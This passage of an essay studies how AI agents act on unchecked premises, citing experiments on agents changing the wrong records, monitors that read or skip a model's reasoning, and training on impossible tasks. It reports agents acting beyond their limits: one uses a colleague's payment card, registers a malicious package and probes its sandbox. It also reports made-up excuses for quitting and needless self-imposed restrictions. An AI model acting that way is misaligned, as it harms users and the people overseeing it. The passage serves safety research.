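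Next, the agent looks up payments for all 4,200 customers and finds that 38 of them paid something last month. It needs to check every customer, because a random sample of 50 would miss all 38 about 63% of the time. The agent can't tell whether the 38 are subscribers or are paying off old invoices, so it should tell the owner what it found and ask, "38 of these customers made a payment last month. Should I keep them?" If it asks only whether to go ahead, she will probably say yes, since she may have forgotten about subscriptions too.

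### Whether agents look

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, ran experiments very close to this example. They borrow from linguistics the idea of a presupposition, something that a request takes for granted. "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" presupposes that only one reservation fits. Under their standard, an agent may act only if each claim behind the action meets one of three conditions:

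- The agent has seen that the claim holds.
- The user has settled it in answer to a question, or has explicitly authorised the action as it stands.
- The agent has told the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone.

In one experiment, agents were given 16 tasks of this kind, each with an irreversible action. The experiment varied what a search revealed when two records fitted the request. The agents were 36 earlier models from many developers and three of the newest: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The table shows how often they acted without asking.

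| What the search returned | Earlier models | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| the only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| one of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| one of two, from a tool described as returning only the first match | 84% | 38–81% |
| one of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| one of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| both records | 20% | 0% |

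A count of two proves that the presupposition is false, yet the earlier models went ahead more than half the time. Most of them could report the count correctly when asked about it separately, but they did not use it to test the request. Whenever the search counted a second record, the newest models opened it and never went ahead.

More reasoning helped here. When Zhao and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of the open model gpt-oss-120b from low to high, the share of runs in which it opened the second record rose from under 10% to over 90%. At high effort, it acted in fewer than 5% of the runs with two records but still acted in nearly all runs with one. Most experiments on flawed questions had worse results, perhaps because a model has no second record to check when a question is missing a number.

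### Writing assumptions down

Another set of tasks tested what happens when the user states the premise. In one, a user asks the agent to delete a folder whose record shows that it contains one item. Among 27 earlier models that acted reliably on empty folders and similar records, 67% of runs ended in deletion or a similar action when the user gave no reason. When the user added "It is empty", which gave the models a claim to compare with the record, the figure fell to 28%. When the claim was true, adding it raised the figure from 83% to 95%.

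This supports proposals to have agents keep a written list of their assumptions, as *Agent-BRACE* does with its labelled claims about the world. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a lighter version, in which the agent reports separate uncertainty scores alongside its reasoning at every step, which can help determine when to seek clarification.

But stating a premise can also backfire. When users ended the reservation request with "There is only one", 18 earlier models acted on a search that counted two in 78% of runs, up from 65% without that sentence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these models test claims about the record they are about to change, but accept claims about other records without checking unless they can see those records. The two sets of tasks also differed in other ways, so this is only one possible explanation. It suggests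 that a list of assumptions is most useful if each entry includes the observation that would refute it.

### Prompts to be careful

The easiest check to add is a line in the instructions. In mathematics, models reported far more errors when warned to look for them. Zhao and colleagues tried a line telling agents to do only what the user's words authorise. When the search counted two records, this line cut the earlier models' rate of acting from 54% to 9%. But it also lowered the rate for most of those models by more than 20 percentage points when only one record existed.

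If the search hid the second record, the line made agents more hesitant without making them more discerning. Every agent then acted about as often with two records as with one, to within 9 points. Zhao and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable when nothing the agent can read differs between the two situations. Until the agent asks its first question, its next move depends only on its instructions and on what it has read so far. The instructions are the same in both situations, so its first move has the same probabilities in both. The result of that move then has the same probabilities too, and so on through the session. Therefore

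P(acts before asking | two records) = P(acts before asking | one record)

If the readable evidence differs a little between the two situations, these probabilities can differ by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions of possible transcripts. That distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two situations give to any one event.

The proof shows that an agent cannot check its premise with an uninformative search tool. The agent can act always, never or at random, but it cannot act when there is one record and hold back when there are two. To do that, it has to ask, or somebody has to give it a better tool.

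Zhao and colleagues show that a better lookup tool can check an agent's premise that it has the right customer's account. They used tau-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers of an online shop, and added a second customer with the same name and postcode as the person making the request. When the lookup returned the second customer's account first, 13 earlier models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest did so in about a fifth. A different lookup required the user's street and returned no account until the street matched. With this lookup, agents could not change the wrong account if the user was truthful, and the earlier models completed 66.5% of the tasks, compared with 66.0% when there was no second customer.

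### Asking for what is missing

An agent can settle some premises only by asking. To ask well, it has to recognise that something is missing and choose a question whose answer would change its plan. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, tested this on 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. They withheld some facts that would change the best plan and similarly worded facts that would not, and let the agent ask about either.

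Four leading models produced unworkable plans on 5% to 28% of tasks when they were given all the facts at the start. When facts were missing, their initial plans were unworkable on 58% to 98% of tasks. By asking questions, the models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the facts that did not. Random questions would have uncovered about the same share of each, so the models were only slightly better than chance at choosing what to ask.

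Training probably explains part of this. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) says that developers mainly train models to answer questions, not to judge when to ask them, and that without a signal for reducing uncertainty, the models fall back on safe, generic questions. In the shop example, one such question would be "Do you have any other requirements?" *LHAW* (2026), a set of long tasks with details removed, finds that agents lack reliable ways to recognise missing information and to ask only when the answer is worth the interruption. Some gaps are harmless because the agent can fill them itself, for instance by listing the contents of a folder, so it should look for the information before asking the user.

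The system also has to ask a question that the user can usefully answer. In the online shop, the two newest models made 14 changes to accounts after raising a doubt about which account was right. None of these changes followed an answer that identified the right account, and ten followed an answer that could not have identified it.

Agents also make the opposite mistake of holding back without good reason. In *OptionWorld* (2026), a test of long-term personal assistants, missing or unassembled information was the most frequent problem, at 30.2%, but restrictions that the agents had imposed on themselves made up another 18.9%. A Qwen model guessed that a record was missing and saved an instruction to retry once a companion entry appeared. On day 24 it reported that it had not retried because no such entry had arrived. It had treated its guess as a premise and waited for an entry it had no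 good reason to expect. Checking the guess might have helped this agent, but more caution would not have.

### A fresh reader

An agent can ask another instance of itself that has not seen the session to check its premises. One instance of Mythos 5 had called most of its observations simulated, but separate instances judged most of them to be signs of a real system. The error came from the session history rather than from a lack of knowledge, so leaving out the history removed much of the error.

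Anthropic found a similar effect when it ran a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8 over the recorded incidents. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could see Mythos 5's written reasoning, and about 50% when it could see only the messages, commands and outputs.

The research model's session gave the opposite result. The monitor raised an alarm only because the model had recognised the harm and written about it in its reasoning. The commands and outputs alone did not trigger an alarm, possibly because they did not show that anyone had been harmed. A fresh reader that never sees the reasoning would therefore have missed this incident. It is sensible to use one reader that sees the reasoning and one that does not, and to investigate if either raises an alarm, though this will produce more false alarms than using one reader.

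Telling a reviewer to find faults also helps, as the software-repair experiments showed, but the instruction has to specify the right kind of fault. Reviewers in those experiments looked for bugs, and a reviewer who did the same with the query that selects 4,200 inactive customers would find none, because the query does what the agent intended. It would be more useful to ask the reviewer to list what must be true for the deletion to do no harm, and to name an observation that would show whether each condition holds, because that answer can be tested in a way that a verdict of "looks safe" can't.

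### An acceptable way to stop

A premise check may show that the task can't be done as set. An agent with no acceptable way to stop then has a strong reason to interpret the result some other way. When Anthropic gave the research model a penalty-free way to end a broken task, the model used it within four turns in every replay that began when its target had disappeared. In replays that began later, during its deliberation about the internet, the model used it only 40% of the time, even when given ten turns.

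The momentum that Anthropic found elsewhere may partly explain the lower rate. Another possibility is that taking the exit depended on believing the environment had failed. By the later point, the model was developing a theory that the flag was still within reach, which implied that the environment was still working. If this explanation is right, an exit works best before the agent has explained away the failure.

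A system must also be able to stop a task when it decides to. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to quit an impossible task, but a software fault kept it running.

Agents may quit whenever work gets difficult. In Mythos 5's training, made-up excuses to give up accounted for 18.6% of the episodes Anthropic flagged for biased reasoning. In one, the model called a task infeasible, reconsidered, and then declared it impossible anyway. Anthropic flagged only 1.7% to 3.4% of episodes, depending on the stage of training, so these excuses appeared in roughly 3 to 6 episodes per thousand. Requiring a justification that somebody can verify is a reasonable safeguard, and a false claim that a task is impossible usually does less harm than an attack on a stranger's computers.

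### Training on impossible tasks

Developers can also train a model to accept that a task is blocked. Anthropic takes an ordinary training task, makes it impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle, and rewards the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. This corrects the incentive that leads models to answer unanswerable questions.

Such tasks belong to a wider group of training environments that teach appropriate boundaries. To measure their effect, Anthropic compared three versions of Mythos 5 on its 12 scenarios for biased reasoning, scored from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

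| Version | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| shared starting point, midway through reinforcement learning | 5.2 | 6 |
| trained onward with more boundary environments | 2.8 | 2 |
| trained onward to the released Mythos 5 | 4.1 | 4 |

Ordinary training lowered the mean score by about 1.1 points, and training with more of these environments lowered it by about 2.4. The difference is encouraging, but it comes from one pair of training runs scored by another model. The released version also differed in that its rewards penalised unnecessary clarifying questions, which could account for some of the gap.

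Anthropic had good reasons to hesitate. It had only early versions of a few such environments, was unsure of their quality, and had weak evidence that they made the model lazier. The model trained without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the drop was within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier runs, and employees found that model much more usable. Anthropic released it, but now calls leaving the environments out a mistake and no longer thinks they were particularly responsible for the laziness.

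Usability can work against premise checks. Someone who tries out a model for a few weeks will be annoyed by many needless questions and will probably never see an accident that a question would have prevented. Their preferences will therefore reflect the annoyance of being asked much better than the benefit. Penalizing unnecessary questions is fair if the developer can tell which ones were unnecessary, but in a training task where every premise happens to be true, every question will look unnecessary.

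Later models also do better on impossible tasks outside security work. Anthropic tested models on coding, data and operations tasks that they could not complete without probing or breaking the boundary of their sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic suspects the improvement comes mainly from having fewer flawed training tasks that reward cheating, so we can't credit all of it to training on legitimate obstacles.

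Training may also have caused the false premise. Anthropic trains its models in many simulated environments, and it suggests that they may therefore lean towards concluding that they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain. In training, that conclusion is nearly always right. For example, when Mythos 5 lacked a card of its own for a ticket purchase, it used a colleague's, reasoning correctly that "it's a sandbox anyway". A habit that is well calibrated in training can still lead to errors on real websites.

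The evidence for this hypothesis is thin. In one group of computer-use tasks, Mythos 5 excused risky or dishonest acts as simulated in about 0.65% of episodes early in training and 0.14% late in training, so training did not seem to be reinforcing the excuse. Opus 5 had a higher late rate, 0.21%, but behaved better in the later tests. The large number of simulated tasks could still make a model tend to assume it is in a simulation, without that tendency showing up in these rates. Even if the hypothesis is right, the assumption does harm only if the model also assumes that anything is acceptable in a simulation.

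### Rules that hold whatever the premise

An agent can avoid relying on a doubtful premise by choosing an action that would be acceptable whether or not the premise is true. Under this rule, an agent unsure whether its surroundings are real would treat the consequences of its actions as real. In the earlier cost-benefit calculation, it would set p, the chance that the target is real, to 1 whenever it is in doubt. Lowering the estimate from 5% to 1%, as Mythos 5 did, would then not change what the agent may do.

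Mythos 5 came close to this form of reasoning, but it checked whether a step would work rather than whether it would be acceptable. Anthropic found five places where the model responded to signs of a real internet by concluding that its next step would work whether the internet was real or simulated. None of the five involved a harmful action. The model later registered a malicious package on PyPI, which it would have ruled out by checking whether each step was acceptable in both cases.

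An agent that followed the rule might have failed the exercise, because publishing that package may have been the intended solution. It could still have attacked the machines named in its task, because the organisers had authorised that whether or not the network was sealed. The rule would probably interfere little with most work, since few ordinary tasks require an action that would be wrong if it were real.

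A rule that applies only when an agent is in doubt doesn't help if the agent has no doubts. In the session of the early Opus 4.6, the model raised the possibility that its targets were unrelated to the exercise in only 1% of its pieces of reasoning. Fixed limits on certain actions apply whether or not the agent has doubts. Anthropic includes some in its constitution for Claude, but it relies mostly on judgement. It wants the model to understand its situation so well that it could construct any rules itself. However, a wrong premise damages the understanding that this judgement depends on. In the same document, Anthropic warns against acting on a seemingly reasonable chain of logic and concedes that the model's behaviour may not always match the document's ideals.

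OpenAI deals with unstated assumptions more directly in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. In an April version, OpenAI (2025) listed, among other risks, an assistant deleting all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". In the October version, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask questions where needed. This is close to the second step of the procedure for the customer records. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record two other changes. In September 2025 the company added principles that agents should act only within a scope agreed with the user, prefer reversible approaches, and minimise and disclose irreversible actions. In August 2026 it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

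In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, however, OpenAI expects its agents to fill in missing details on their own rather than ask about everything, while carefully controlling side effects. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the guidance around five values, so that models can use judgement in cases their instructions don't cover. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases. That matters for premises because an agent deciding whether to delete files rarely needs an example when it knows the files are wanted, but does need help when it has some reason to think they are not.

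Neither company's text shows how its models behave. When Zhao and colleagues made an action reversible and gave 13 earlier models a tool to undo it, the models that had held back acted more often. Telling the user was supposed to justify acting more freely when the action could be undone. But of the 12 models that acted after seeing a count of two records, 11 told the user about the second record in at most half of those runs.

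### Objections and replies

Premises are endless. The shop's agent could go on to ask whether the payments table is complete, whether the clock is right, or whether the message really came from the owner, and each check would rest on further premises. But an agent doesn't need certainty about all of them. A check is worth making if

chance that the premise is false × chance that the check reveals it × loss prevented > cost of the check

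If a premise has a 2% chance of being false, a check has a 90% chance of catching the error, and acting on the error would cause a loss equal to 500 minutes of work, the check is worth up to nine minutes. If the chance that the premise is false is only 0.1%, the check is worth less than half a minute. That chance is the least reliable of the three estimates, which is a reason to allow more time for checking when the loss would be large.

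This calculation can't include a premise that nobody has thought of. Reversible actions are the best protection against errors in such premises. If the agent archives the 4,200 records for three months instead of deleting them, a customer who loses access can complain and get the account back, whichever premise was false. Archiving also depends on premises, such as that affected customers will notice within the three months, but they are fewer and easier to test.

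A checker built from the same model may share the error. A fresh instance removes mistakes that built up during the session, as it did for Mythos 5, but it keeps any mistake that training put into every copy, such as an outdated idea of what year it is. A model from another developer might help with that kind of mistake. Changing the model doesn't help when the evidence itself is uninformative. When a search hid the second record, the newest models from both Anthropic and OpenAI acted at least 93% of the time.

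The most serious objection is that a biased check can leave an agent worse off than no check. The research model tested whether the internet was real and reached the wrong answer in 75% of replays. Suppose an agent is 80% sure of its premise, and a check confirms the premise 95% of the time when it is true and 75% of the time when it is false. A confirmation should raise the agent's confidence only to about 84%. But if the agent believes the check confirms a false premise only 5% of the time, its confidence rises to 98.7%. A second confirmation raises it to 99.9%, above the 99.5% at which the agent in the earlier database example stopped asking for approval. The correct figure after two confirmations would be about 87%, even if the checks were independent.

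Developers can reduce this danger by planting false premises in test tasks and measuring how often a check still passes. They can also have the agent record what result would count against its premise before it looks, and have separate software compare the result with the record. With the customer records, the agent would write "any payment in the past year means the account is in use" before running the search. It could then no longer dismiss the 38 payments it found as probably old invoices.
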